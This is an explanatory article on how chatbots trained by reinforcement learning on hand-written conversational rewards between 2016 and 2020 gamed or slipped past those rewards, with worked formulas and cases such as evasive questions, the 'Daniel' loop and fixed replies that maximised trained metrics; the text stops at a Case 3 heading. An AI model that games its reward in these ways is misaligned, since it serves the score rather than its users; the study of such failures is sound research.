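# How chatbots exploited hand-written conversational rewards, 2016–2020

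## How chatbots were trained on hand-written rewards

A hand-written conversational reward is a formula that scores a chatbot's replies for some quality its designers associate with good conversation, such as asking questions, sounding positive, avoiding repetition or being easy to answer. Between 2016 and 2020, a few research groups trained small neural chatbots to score well on these formulas. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a score for each and shifts towards those that score higher. Some of the bots scored well in ways nobody wanted. They got stuck in loops, asked a question in every turn, repeated the same question or gushed. This is called specification gaming, which means scoring highly on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

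### Learning to talk by prediction

The bots were sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) models, neural networks that read one text and write another word by word. An early chatbot of this type came from Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*. It used a recurrent network, which takes in a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary forward as a list of numbers. The network reads the user's message to the end, and from the summary it then computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary as the opening word of the reply. The program picks a word, feeds it back in, gets fresh probabilities for the next word, and carries on until it picks a special symbol that ends the sentence. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

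p(reply | message) = p(word 1 | message) × p(word 2 | message, word 1) × p(word 3 | message, words 1 and 2) × …

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network to maximise the probability it assigns to the replies that actually followed in a corpus of conversations. Vinyals and Le trained a general-purpose bot on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. Subtitle files do not mark who is speaking, so they treated each line as a reply to the line before. The bot managed short, plausible exchanges, but Vinyals and Le acknowledged that it was optimising the wrong objective, because people talk to exchange information over a longer stretch of conversation and predicting the next sentence does not capture that.

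All these systems are tiny by current standards. The bots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, 2019) chained three recurrent networks (one to read the message, one to keep track of the conversation, one to write) and chose from a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Vinyals and Le's subtitle bot had a vocabulary of 100,000. *A Review of Dialogue Systems* (Patlan, Tripathi and Korde, 2021) already described a chatbot with 2.6 billion adjustable parameters. The behavior of the small bots therefore doesn't measure how a present-day assistant behaves.

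### Why the bots said "I don't know"

Likelihood training was notorious for producing bots that tended to answer "I don't know", or something equally empty, whatever the user typed. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) listed the ranked candidate replies of a four-layer model with 1,000 units per layer. For the message "How old are you?", the top candidate was "I don't know." with a score of −0.79, while "Twenty-five." scored −1.64. The scores are average log-likelihoods, so if the logarithms are natural, they correspond to probabilities of roughly 45% and 19% for a typical word of the reply.

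The model favored "I don't know" partly because the phrase was common. It occurred in 0.45% of the training sentences, a high share for one phrase in so varied a corpus, and it can follow almost any question. Specific answers also split the probability of an age being given. "Twenty-five.", "Five." and "Eight." were all on the list, with nearly equal scores. "I don't know" has fewer close alternatives, so it was a sound prediction, which is what the model was trained to make. But it is a poor reply because, as Li, Monroe and colleagues noted in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016), it closes the conversation down.

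The 2015 remedy left the training alone and changed how the program picked among candidates. One version subtracts from a reply's score a multiple of its probability regardless of the message:

score = log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A related version favours replies from which one could guess the original message, which is difficult when the reply is "I don't know". On Twitter data, this version more than doubled the share of distinct words among all generated words, from 0.023 to 0.051. But both versions still scored a reply by its fit with what came before, not by where the conversation would go next.

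### What reinforcement learning added

The 2016 team gave two reasons for turning to reinforcement learning: it can credit a reply for its effects several turns later, and it let developers write their own idea of a good conversation into the score. It also has a technical advantage, because it needs only the score and not the score's derivatives. Ordinary neural training needs those derivatives, which measure how the score would change if each weight in the network changed slightly. A check for a question mark in a finished sentence has no useful derivative, and picking one word out of many breaks the chain of calculation between the score and the weights, as Saleh and colleagues point out.

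In reinforcement learning, a chatbot's policy is the rule that gives each possible next word or reply a probability. An action is what the bot produces, which may be a whole reply, as in the 2016 work, or a single word, as in that of Jaques and colleagues. The state is whatever part of the conversation the bot takes into account, and the reward is the number it receives in return. Uc-Cetina, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues (2022) point out in *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* that the learner can change its policy but not the reward function. Training therefore cannot add anything the designers left out of the reward formula.

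REINFORCE is a training method that raises the probability of sampled replies in proportion to the reward they earned. In symbols, the change to the network's weights is proportional to

(R − b) × ∇ log p(reply | conversation so far)

Here R is the reward, which includes later turns if the designers want them to count. The symbol ∇ marks the direction to move the weights to make the reply more probable. The baseline b is often the average reward so far. Training makes a reply more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if it is below.

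Suppose a user writes "I went hiking on Sunday", and the bot has only two possible replies: "I don't know", with a probability of 80%, and "Where did you go?", with a probability of 20%. The reward formula gives 1 point to any reply that contains both a question word and a question mark, and 0 to any other reply. The bot samples each reply once. The average reward, which serves as the baseline, is 0.5, so the question scores half a point above it and "I don't know" scores half a point below. With a step size of 1, the two updates together raise the log-odds of the question by 1, which increases its probability from 20% to about 40%. Four more rounds raise it to 65%, 83%, 93% and then 97%.

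In this small case the training works, because "Where did you go?" is a better reply to a returning hiker than "I don't know". But the reward did not take the hike into account. "What is your name?" would have earned the same point, and would earn it again in each later turn. A real network also uses the same weights for every message, so training it to ask a question here is likely to make questions more common in its other replies.

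Real training is much noisier than this. A bot that picks from 20,000 words at every step has hundreds of times as many options as a program learning an Atari game with a few tens of actions. A single reward for a reply, or for several turns, also changes the probability of every word in it, including words that had nothing to do with the score. Saleh and colleagues call this difficulty of assigning credit the main obstacle for word-by-word methods.

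Q-learning takes a different route. Instead of adjusting reply probabilities directly, the program estimates for each possible next word the total reward it can expect from there on if it picks that word. It corrects the estimates with the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where s is the conversation so far, a the word, r the reward received, and s′ the conversation with the word added. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one, which consists of the reward just received plus the best estimate for what follows, discounted by a factor γ below 1. The step size α decides how much of the gap to close. The bot then prefers words with high estimates. In 2016 Li and colleagues avoided Q-learning because its estimates can lie orders of magnitude away from the numbers in a likelihood-trained network, which makes such a network an awkward starting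 point. Jaques and colleagues used Q-learning in 2019 and started from a trained network all the same.

The researchers also needed a conversation partner for the bot, so they used self-play, in which the chatbot talks to a copy of itself. The copy is inexpensive to run and always available. They kept the conversations short. The 2016 team simulated at most five turns because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially, and Saleh and colleagues stopped at seven utterances because longer exchanges tended to degenerate and wander off the topic. The copy does not get annoyed or leave when the bot repeats a question, so the training penalises repetition only if the reward formula does.

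Offline reinforcement learning trains a bot on a fixed log of past conversations, so the bot cannot try new replies during training. Jaques and colleagues chose it because conversations with people are expensive to collect and because they wanted to test a bot before deploying it. The drawback is a bias towards overestimation. Q-learning always takes the highest of several noisy estimates, so it tends to favour words it has overrated. Trying those words in live conversation would soon reveal the mistake, but a bot trained only on a log may never get that feedback.

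### Why chit-chat needed made-up scores

For some dialogue systems, the reward is close to obvious. A program that books flights or tables has a form to fill in (date, destination, number of people), and the task is complete once the form is full. The Stanford dissertation *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) calls this explicit definition of the goal the great advantage of such systems. In chit-chat, which has no such form, many different replies to the same message can be right, and *The Rapidly Changing Landscape of Conversational Agents* (2018) concludes from this that there is no quantitative way to evaluate how well a chit-chat model performs. Jaques and colleagues say that the true reward function for dialogue is unknown.

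In the review by Patlan and colleagues, a form-filling system loses points for each extra question because it delays the booking, while a conversational system gains points for keeping a non-trivial exchange going. Whether a question is good depends on the purpose of the conversation, and nobody can write down that purpose for chit-chat.

The 2016 team thought that asking people to judge replies would be ideal. Jaques and colleagues tried this by letting users vote individual replies up or down, but even when instructed to vote, users did so too rarely to provide a good training signal. So the designers wrote proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what they wanted.

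The researchers chose what to reward based on studies of how people communicate. Li and colleagues drew on linguistic work about how one turn in a conversation constrains the next, and rewarded replies that were easy to answer. The 2019 studies drew on the psychology of listening, where asking questions counts as an active listening skill and where paraphrasing and matching the other person's style help a conversation along. Jaques and colleagues added laughter, which research on humour connects with solidarity. These choices were reasonable, and in people such behaviours probably are informative, since somebody who asks a question has usually listened and wants to know the answer. But the research describes people who were not being rewarded for asking questions. A simple formula can detect a question but not whether the speaker was listening.

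### Specification gaming and its look-alikes

Jaques and colleagues wrote that their plain Q-learning bot had come to "trivially exploit the reward function", which describes specification gaming. Calling a case specification gaming requires three kinds of evidence. The bot must score high on the reward formula. Transcripts or human ratings must show that its conversation is bad by the standard the formula was meant to serve. Finally, a comparison with the same bot before reinforcement learning must show that training for a high score caused the bad behaviour. All three groups started from an already trained seq2seq bot, so this comparison is possible in principle.

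Without a comparison from before reward training, one can easily mistake a model that was poor from the start for one that gamed its reward. In the 2016 work, two copies of a bot with only likelihood training and the 2015 re-ranking began a conversation with "Where are you going?" and within three turns were endlessly exchanging "See you later". No conversational reward had shaped that bot. The researchers blamed likelihood training, which takes no account of repetition. Saleh and colleagues likewise found that their Transformer, a newer type of network, was highly repetitive even though they had not trained it by reinforcement learning.

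Other chatbots talked badly because they never learned the reward properly. Jaques and colleagues tested discrete batch-constrained Q-learning, which samples candidate words from the original chatbot and picks the one with the highest estimated value. On seven-point scales, people rated its conversation 1.64 for quality, 1.87 for fluency and 3.13 for diversity. Plain Q-learning scored 2.20 for diversity. The extra variety was mostly randomness because, according to the researchers, the value estimates had become unrealistic for ordinary language and the method kept choosing strange words.

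Saleh and colleagues report a milder case, in which word-level REINFORCE reduced repetition less than their own method did. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning, one word at a time, whether a whole sentence has come up before. When a bot trained against repetition keeps repeating itself and its score has hardly moved, the problem is in the learning, and a better reward formula would not fix it.

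## Case 1. Penalising messages that invite "I don't know"

In 2016 Li and colleagues tried to get rid of "I don't know" with a score that penalised a message if the other speaker was likely to give a dull reply. They called the quality they wanted "ease of answering". Most people who compared the resulting bot with its predecessor thought it held better conversations. It also developed a habit of ending its turn with a question.

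### Two copies in conversation

In the first of three training stages, the team trained an ordinary seq2seq model by maximum likelihood on about 80 million examples from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film subtitles. Each example paired a line of dialogue with the two lines before it.

Self-play from this starting point would have filled the practice conversations with "I don't know", so the team added a second training stage before self-play. The bot sampled candidate replies, and a REINFORCE-type method made those with high mutual information more probable. This reward was essentially the 2015 re-ranking score, which is high when the message makes the reply likely and the reply makes the message easy to guess. At first the reward applied only to the last words of a reply, while ordinary prediction covered the rest. The team gradually extended the reward backwards until it covered the whole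 reply.

The two copies then started talking to each other. One copy received an opening message, and they took turns from there. At each turn, a copy took the last two turns as input and generated five candidate replies. Training began with two-turn conversations and gradually lengthened them to at most five turns. Each sentence received its reward when it was complete, but the update for every turn used the total reward for the whole conversation, so an early message could benefit from a good later turn.

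The team also filtered the opening messages, keeping the 0.8 million out of 10 million that were least likely to draw the response "I don't know what you are talking about". They did this to avoid openings such as "why?", which give the other speaker nothing to respond to. Every practice conversation therefore started from a message that was already easy to answer, by much the same standard that the reward used.

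### A score for the answer a message provokes

For the reward itself, the team wrote a list of eight dull responses that seq2seq models produce very often, among them "I have no idea" and "I don't know what you are talking about". The score of a message a is

r1 = −(1/8) × Σ (1/Nₛ) × log p(s | a)

The sum runs over the eight dull responses s. Nₛ is the number of words in s, and dividing by it keeps longer phrases from dominating the score. The probability p(s | a) that s follows a comes from the first-stage seq2seq model, which stays fixed while the chatbot's policy changes. The list doesn't cover every dull response, but Li and colleagues argued that many others lie close to these eight in the model's internal representation, so a bot that avoids the eight should also avoid much of the rest.

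Suppose someone asks the bot what its sister does for a living, and the two candidate replies are "I don't know" and "She calibrates mass spectrometers". This table uses invented probabilities and two dull phrases instead of the eight.

| The bot's reply | Probability that "I have no idea" follows (4 words) | Probability that "I don't know what you are talking about" follows (8 words) | r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
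| "I don't know." | 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 | 0.2⁸ = 0.0000026 | (2.30 + 1.61) / 2 = 1.96 |
| "She calibrates mass spectrometers." | 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 | 0.4⁸ = 0.00066 | (1.61 + 0.92) / 2 = 1.26 |

The figure 2.30 is the negative natural logarithm of 0.0001 (9.21) divided by the number of words, four. The other entries are calculated the same way. The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that film characters answer "I don't know" with something like "Well, find out" and respond to a remark about mass spectrometers with confusion. Under that assumption, the evasive reply scores 0.69 higher, although it is the kind of reply the team wanted to eliminate.

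So r1 penalises the bot for provoking a dull answer, but not for giving one. Still, one dull line tends to bring on another. Two copies of the mutual-information bot, for instance, got stuck in a loop in which one kept saying "I don't know what you are talking about" and the other kept replying that its partner was the one who didn't know. The penalty therefore probably did discourage many dull replies indirectly. *Deep RL with Hierarchical Action Exploration for Dialogue Generation* (2023) takes a more direct approach, with one of four rewards based on how similar the bot's own reply is to a set of dull responses.

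The formula also leaves out the message that the bot is replying to, so "What's your name?" gets the same r1 after a question about a sister as after a remark about the weather. If r1 were the whole reward, the best policy would be to answer every message with the single sentence that has the highest r1. That sentence could be a stock question that film characters always answer, or nonsense after which the fixed model happens to predict more nonsense. The model learned its probabilities from subtitles, and they are largely accidental for text that looks nothing like a subtitle.

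Because r1 uses a logarithm, the incentive to make dull answers less likely does not weaken once they are rare. Halving the average probability of each word in the dull phrases always adds 0.69 to r1, even if the phrases were already almost impossible. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) simplifies the formula to the negative of the probability of a dull response, which would level off near zero.

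### A guard against nonsense

The team foresaw that a reply might earn a high reward and still be ungrammatical or incoherent. To prevent this they added a coherence score:

r3 = (1/Nₐ) × log p(a | last two turns) + (1/N_q) × log p_backward(q | a)

Here q is the message the bot is replying to, and Nₐ and N_q are the lengths of the reply and the message in words. The first term is high when the seq2seq model gives the reply a high probability at this point in the conversation. The second term comes from a model trained in reverse, which estimates how likely the message is given the reply. Nonsense scores low on the first term, while a sentence that fits everywhere scores low on the second because the message cannot be inferred from it. According to *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, the coherence score was mainly meant to counterbalance the rest of the reward, which on its own favours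 changing the topic so often that users cannot follow.

The full reward was

r = 0.25 × r1 + 0.25 × r2 + 0.5 × r3

where r2 is a penalty on repetition, the subject of Case 2. In the example of the sister, the lead of 0.69 in r1 is worth only 0.17 in the total, and a lead of 0.35 in r3 would cancel it. The spectrometer reply is unlikely to get that from the first term of r3, since "I don't know" is such a common phrase. It has a better chance on the second term, because it suggests that somebody has just asked about a woman's job.

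That second term can itself be gamed. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained a Transformer chatbot with the backward probability as its only reward. The reward rose steadily, but the bot easily fell into repeating the user's message, which makes the message very easy to guess. They noted that training with recurrent networks had gone differently, and suspected that the Transformer's greater capacity made it easier to get trapped in such a solution. The 2016 bot was a recurrent network, and its reward combined the backward term with the forward one, so it would not necessarily have done the same.

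### What the bot said

Li and colleagues printed a random sample of replies to nine messages. Four of the new bot's nine replies end in a question, compared with one of nine from the mutual-information bot it started as. When asked "How old are you?", the mutual-information bot replied "I'm 16." and the new one replied "I'm 16, why are you asking?" The team noticed this tendency themselves. The reward contained no bonus for questions, unlike the rewards in Cases 3 and 4. The most likely explanation is r1, because a question narrows down what can come next, so the fixed model gives more probability to possible answers and less to the dull phrases.

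Some of these questions are good conversation. "About what?" is a sensible response to "We'd have to talk to him.", and "Why?" is a natural response to "I don't want to go home tonight.", even though the team had rejected the same word as an opening message. Others are evasive. Asked "What's your full name?", the bot replied "What's yours?", which is very easy to answer but doesn't give a name. The older bot's reply, "I have no idea.", was hardly better.

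After training, the bot still said "I don't know". In one simulated conversation between two copies of the bot, the first said it was going to the police station, the second offered to come along, and the first replied that the second was not going anywhere. The seventh turn was "I don't know what you are talking about." In a conversation about age, the same sentence appeared in the fifth turn, straight after the question "What made you think so?" The mutual-information bot had produced it in its fourth turn. Li and colleagues claimed only that the new bot lasts longer before it falls into "conversational black holes".

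The bot went on using this phrase even though it was trained against it. This was possible because r1 doesn't measure whether a dull answer actually arrives. It penalises the turn before, using the fixed model's estimate of how likely a dull answer is, and that model may well have rated one unlikely after "What made you think so?" The copy that then produced the dull sentence lost nothing through r1 for being dull, since its own r1 depended on what was likely to come next.

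The team also found that the bot sometimes moved to a less relevant topic mid-conversation. They saw this as a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition, set by the reward's weights. They saw a deeper problem in that a manual reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation". *Teaching Machines to Converse*, the dissertation that retells the experiment, adds that manual rewards can produce suboptimal replies and that rewards from people, which the team considered ideal, are costly and hard to scale up. Its next chapter replaces the manual reward with a network that learns to tell human dialogue from machine dialogue.

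### Longer conversations and the judges' verdict

To measure conversation length, the team started simulations from 1,000 test messages and limited each to fewer than eight turns. They counted a conversation as over when a copy gave a dull response, or when two consecutive utterances by the same copy shared more than 80% of their words.

| | Plain seq2seq | Mutual information | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
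| Average simulated turns | 2.68 | 3.40 | 4.48 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.0062 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Distinct word pairs, relative to all words | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| BLEU (overlap with the actual next line in the corpus) | 1.17 | 1.44 | 1.28 |

The gain in length is weak evidence of better conversation, because the measure is so similar to the reward. The program recognised dull responses by matching them against a list of eight phrases, and r1 also relies on eight dull phrases. The overlap rule resembles the repetition penalty. Two copies that traded unrelated questions until the cap would have scored highly. The full reward gained 1.80 turns over plain seq2seq, but the mutual-information stage had already contributed 0.72 of them.

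The diversity figures are more reassuring. This bot had the highest share of distinct words of the three, whereas a bot that gave the same all-purpose reply every time would have a share close to zero. The team was not surprised that BLEU fell from 1.44 to 1.28, since self-play no longer trained the bot to predict the next line.

The best evidence for the method comes from human judgments. Crowdworkers compared the new bot with the mutual-information bot on 500 single replies for overall quality, 500 for how easy they were to answer, and 200 simulated five-turn conversations. Three judges assessed each item.

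| What the judges compared | Preferred the new bot | Preferred the mutual-information bot | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a whole conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |
| Ease of answering a reply | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a single reply | 40% | 36% | 24% |

The second row directly checks r1, the formula used as a stand-in for ease of answering. People did find the replies easier to answer, but this evidence is slightly weaker than it looks. *Teaching Machines to Converse* reproduces the instructions, which promised a bonus to workers whose judgements on the same item agreed. Workers hoping to agree with two strangers had a reason to go by an obvious cue, such as a question mark.

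The judges' ratings of whole conversations depended less on the reward formula, since nobody asked them to count dull phrases. They preferred the new bot by six to one. On single replies the difference was slight, as the team had expected of a bot trained for the long run. The judges were reading conversations between two copies of a bot, each as long as the longest in training, so it remains unknown how the bot would have done with a person or over twenty turns.

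It is hard to call this case specification gaming, because the people who compared the bot before and after self-play mostly thought its conversation had improved. The evasive questions and changes of topic are side effects of a reward that, overall, did much of what its designers wanted.

### No test of the penalty alone

All of Li and colleagues' results come from the mixture of three scores, on top of the mutual-information stage and the selected openings. They did not test r1 alone, and the dissertation doesn't report such a test either, so attributing the questions to r1 is an inference. The backward half of the coherence score could also have encouraged them, since "why are you asking?" strongly suggests that somebody has just asked something.

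*Improving a Sequence-to-Sequence NLP Model Using a Reinforcement Learning Policy Algorithm* (Jabri, Aboulbichr and El ouaazizi, 2022) adds little independent support for the 2016 results. It uses the same three rewards with the same weights, presents the combination as novel, and reports average lengths of 4.63, 3.54 and 2.76 turns. But all nine of its sample replies match those from 2016 word for word, which would be very unlikely if the two networks had been trained separately. It also does not test r1 alone.

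There is no known run that used the ease-of-answering reward (r1) by itself, and no known example of degenerate text produced under it. The GitHub repository *RL Chatbot* offers trained seq2seq and reinforcement-learning chatbots for download, so anyone could try an experiment of this general kind. The prediction that r1 alone would lead to one fixed sentence rests on the formula and on results with other scores.

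The idea behind r1 has held up rather well as a way of measuring conversation. In *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood*, De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues (2022) scored chatbots by how likely a language model was to continue the conversation with one of five complaints, such as "You're really confusing." The less likely the complaints, the higher people tended to rate the conversation. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.51 for single turns and 0.69 for whole dialogues, better than any of the twelve other automatic measures they compared. However, De Bruyn and colleagues chose the five complaints using the same data, which inflates the result. Unlike r1, their measure also takes the earlier conversation into account.

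A metric that is good for evaluating chatbots can still be a bad training objective. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* warns that when developers train directly on an automatic metric, gaming may occur without their noticing. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) tried to provoke this. They paired each of six automatic metrics, all computed by trained networks, with each of three dialogue datasets. For each of the 18 pairings, they ran reinforcement learning ten times to train a chatbot to maximise the score, then examined the run with the highest reward.

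In 13 of the 18 pairings, the bot gave the same reply whatever the user wrote. In the other five, it copied the user's words, either wholesale or into a template. Six of the 13 fixed replies end in a stock question. One of them, "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?", scored 0.985 on a metric on which human replies averaged 0.898.

These metrics took the conversation into account, yet the bots still found a reply that scored well regardless of what had been said. Since r1 doesn't depend on the conversation at all, training on it seems at least as likely to produce a fixed reply, provided the search is thorough enough. The 2016 search was modest, as the team could run only five candidates per step and five turns per conversation. The other two scores also made up three quarters of the reward's weight.

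## Case 2. Loops that a repetition penalty did not see

The 2016 reward also penalized repetition. Li and colleagues called this part of the reward "information flow" because they wanted each copy of the bot to contribute something new at every turn. But as an example of the bot's errors, they published a conversation in which two copies trained on the reward still asked each other's name and age over and over.

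### A bonus for differing from one's last turn

The encoder, the part of a seq2seq model that reads text, turns each utterance into a list of numbers. The reward compares the list for a speaker's new turn with the list for the same speaker's previous turn. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

r2 = −log cos(h_previous, h_new)

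| Cosine between the two turns | r2 | Share of the total reward (weight 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (nearly the same) | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 (very different) | 1.61 | 0.40 |

r2 works as a bonus that the bot loses by repeating itself, although the team described it as a penalty. An exact repeat earns 0, and the bonus grows as the two turns become less similar. It has no upper limit, since each halving of the cosine adds another 0.69. The formula is undefined for a cosine of zero or below, and the paper does not explain how the team handled such cases.

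The printed formula also mistakenly puts "cos" in front of a fraction that is already the cosine. Taken literally, that would reverse the reward, giving 0.62 for an exact repeat and 0 for two turns whose vectors are at right angles. The surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear. Jabri and colleagues reprinted the error in 2022, next to a note that higher similarity means a lower reward.

A bot can also collect the bonus by changing the subject. Suppose a copy has just said "My sister plays the cello", and its next turn could be either "She practises every evening" or "Have you ever been to Norway?" If the cosines with its previous turn are 0.5 and 0.2 (invented values), the question about Norway earns 0.92 more in r2, or 0.23 more in the total. The coherence score has a weight of 0.5, so it would have to be 0.46 higher for the reply about practising to cancel this. The formula doesn't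 distinguish between adding something to a topic and dropping it. This probably contributed to the drift into less relevant topics that the team noticed.

### Two Danielses, both twelve

In the published loop, copy A first asks "What's your name?" and B answers "Daniel." A asks "How old are you?" and B replies "Twelve. What's your name?" A says its name is Daniel too. B asks A's age, and A replies "Twelve. What's your name?" In the eighth turn B answers "Daniel." again, A asks its age again, and the conversation continues this way.

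The reward makes these comparisons in the first eight turns:

| Speaker | Turns compared | Earlier turn | Later turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 3 | "What's your name?" | "How old are you?" |
| B | 2 and 4 | "Daniel." | "Twelve. What's your name?" |
| A | 3 and 5 | "How old are you?" | "Daniel." |
| B | 4 and 6 | "Twelve. What's your name?" | "How old are you?" |
| A | 5 and 7 | "Daniel." | "Twelve. What's your name?" |
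| B | 6 and 8 | "How old are you?" | "Daniel." |

No pair shares a word. The paper doesn't give the cosines, and the encoder may well have placed the two questions fairly close together, since both ask for personal details. But none of these comparisons is between identical turns, so the loop can keep earning the bonus indefinitely.

The conversation cycles through three utterances. Because the speakers alternate, each returns to the same utterance only after six turns. In a loop of one or two utterances, both speakers would repeat their own last turn and r2 would drop to zero, so three is the shortest cycle that comparing each turn with the speaker's last one would not detect.

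A penalty that also compared each turn with the other speaker's turns would have penalized the second "Daniel." in turn 5. But it would also have discouraged normal exchanges, such as answering "See you later" with "See you later".

### Short memory and short practice

Li and colleagues blamed the loop on the limited history they considered, which was only the last two turns. In turn 4, B's input was "Daniel." and "How old are you?", and in turn 7, A's input was the same two lines. A and B use the same network, so if the program always picks its top-ranked reply, it must give the same reply both times, and the loop cannot end after that.

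A longer memory would have included the repetition in the bot's input, but the reward still would not have penalised it, because r2 compared only neighbouring turns of one speaker. The team also had little incentive to extend the memory. Their next project, *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017), again used two preceding utterances, because they had found that more context improved seq2seq models only very slightly. They did penalise words the bot had already generated, which sharply reduced replies like "no. no. no. no."

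The five-turn limit on practice conversations probably mattered too, although this is an inference, not the team's own explanation. The paper counts every utterance as a turn. It numbers utterances individually in the printed conversations, and its "previous two turns" are one sentence from each copy. In the "Daniel" loop, neither speaker exactly repeats itself until turn 8. A practice conversation would have ended before then, so even a reward based on comparing each turn with everything the speaker had said before would not have penalised the loop for exact repeats during training.

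The evaluation was also poorly suited to finding such loops. The length test, like r2, compared only a speaker's consecutive turns, so the "Daniel" conversation would have reached the cap and counted among the longest. The judges who preferred the new bot's conversations read only five turns, and the first five turns of this one look like two children introducing themselves. *WeaSuL* (2021), which trained a chatbot against a simulated user, still checked only consecutive utterances for an 80% match but allowed up to 20 turns, so the loop could run three times and pass for a sustained conversation.

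### Was the reward to blame?

The loop is bad conversation, but it probably scored well because the questions are easy to answer, the answers fit them, and neither speaker repeats its last turn. However, there is little evidence that training on the reward caused the looping, because the bot was already doing it before self-play.

In the earlier bot's "See you later" conversation, A says the phrase in turn 3 and B says it back in turn 4, which is a normal goodbye. The loop starts when A repeats the phrase in turn 5 and B repeats it in turn 6. That bot had not been trained on r2, but r2 would have given both repeats zero. It would also have given zero to the repeats in the bot's other loop, which alternates between two sentences about not knowing.

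Both older loops are of a kind that r2 discourages, while the new bot's published loop is of the shortest kind that r2 misses. This difference would be expected if training had removed the detectable loops and left the others. But Li and colleagues reported only that cycles "sometimes" occurred. They did not count loops of either kind before and after training, so the earlier bot may also have produced three-part loops.

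The detectable loops may not even have disappeared. The earlier bot got stuck on two sentences about not knowing, and one sample conversation from the new bot ends with the same two sentences. The printed conversation stops too soon to show whether the new bot got stuck as well.

The reward may have helped to create the loop. In "Twelve. What's your name?", the bot adds a question to its answer, and that question leads back to "Daniel." Adding questions became more common with this training, probably because of the ease-of-answering score. Even so, "blind spot" describes the case better than "specification gaming", because the reward failed to remove a fault the bot already had, and a single transcript cannot show that it made the fault worse.

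The loop also depends on self-play, since the partner has to keep repeating the same questions and answers. The published transcript therefore doesn't show how often such a loop would have occurred with people.

### Counting repeated words across a conversation

A later repetition reward covered the whole conversation. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, trained chatbots on logged conversations with people, then had new users chat with the bots and rate them. They used two scores that lowered the reward as the number of repeated words rose, one for repeats within an utterance and the other for repeats within the conversation.

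The conversation score would have penalized the "Daniel" loop. Each time a speaker completed the cycle, that speaker would repeat "Daniel", "twelve", "name" and "old", and the reward would fall by the penalty for about four repeated words.

Counting repeated words also misses some repetition, because the program leaves out stop words, very common words such as "you" and "are", before it counts. Standard lists also include "how", "what" and "do", so with such a list a bot could ask "How are you?" or "What do you do?" in every turn without penalty. But a bot that stayed on the subject of someone's dog would lose reward for saying "dog" again. The score also favours short replies because it is a count, not a proportion.

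The bot could also lose reward for repeating a line that was no longer in its input. The underlying chatbot discarded everything more than five utterances back, and a speaker in the "Daniel" loop repeats itself after six.

### The best-rated single reward, but still less variety

Jaques and colleagues trained eight bots on one type of reward each, counting the two repetition scores as one type. They also trained bots on a mixture of rewards in which each repetition score had a weight of 0.15, so the two together made up 30% of the total weight. All the single-reward bots used KL-control, which penalizes a bot for drifting from the language prior (the chatbot before reinforcement learning). The total in this table is the sum of five ratings on seven-point scales.

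| Bot | Diversity | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.05 | 2.65 | 16.03 |
| Rewarded only for avoiding repetition | 2.95 | 2.48 | 15.48 |
| Mixed reward with KL-control (two versions) | 2.65 and 2.30 | 2.23 and 1.98 | 12.18 and 11.30 |
| Mixed reward without KL-control (Batch Q) | 1.15 | 1.30 | 8.70 |

The bot rewarded for avoiding repetition had the highest total score of the eight. The bot rewarded for using the same words as the user came second, with 14.60. Each bot had 40 ratings, and the 95% confidence intervals were about two points either way, so the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

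The winner came first for fluency (3.78) and empathy (3.65), but fifth for overall quality. For diversity, it came third among the bots trained with reinforcement learning, behind those rewarded for making users laugh (3.05) and for matching the user's words (2.98). People rated it much less diverse than the bot trained without reinforcement learning, and the confidence intervals for those two ratings do not overlap.

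The researchers also measured repetition in the conversations with users. The bots trained by reinforcement learning, even those with KL-control, repeated themselves more than the original chatbot, both within utterances and across conversations. The measurements compare training methods, so they don't show how much the bot trained only to avoid repetition repeated itself.

The bots did worse on the repetition reward than before, so they were not gaming it. Jaques and colleagues suggested that the log, which held 45,179 pairs of user messages and bot replies, was too small. They thought the bots had narrowed their output to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards in the log.

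Jaques and colleagues did not test this by varying the size of the log, but their two studies allow a rough comparison. The 2020 paper includes a second set of ratings, for bots built on a larger starting chatbot. The average ratings for the reinforcement-learning methods in that set match those they published in 2019, when the log held only 14,232 pairs. The starting chatbot in that set scored 4.66 for diversity, and the two KL-control versions scored 3.42 and 2.82, losses of 1.24 and 1.84 points. With the log three times as large, the losses were 1.40 and 1.75. More data did not noticeably reduce the problem, though the two sets also used different starting chatbots, and the rewards listed in 2019 did not include one for avoiding repetition.

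The other parts of the mixed reward may have contributed to the loops. They rewarded questions and cheerful language, which a bot can produce with the same few phrases in any conversation, and 70% of the mixed reward's weight had nothing to do with repetition. A bot could therefore gain more from a stock phrase than it lost by repeating it.

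## Case 3. A question in every turn, learned from logged conversations

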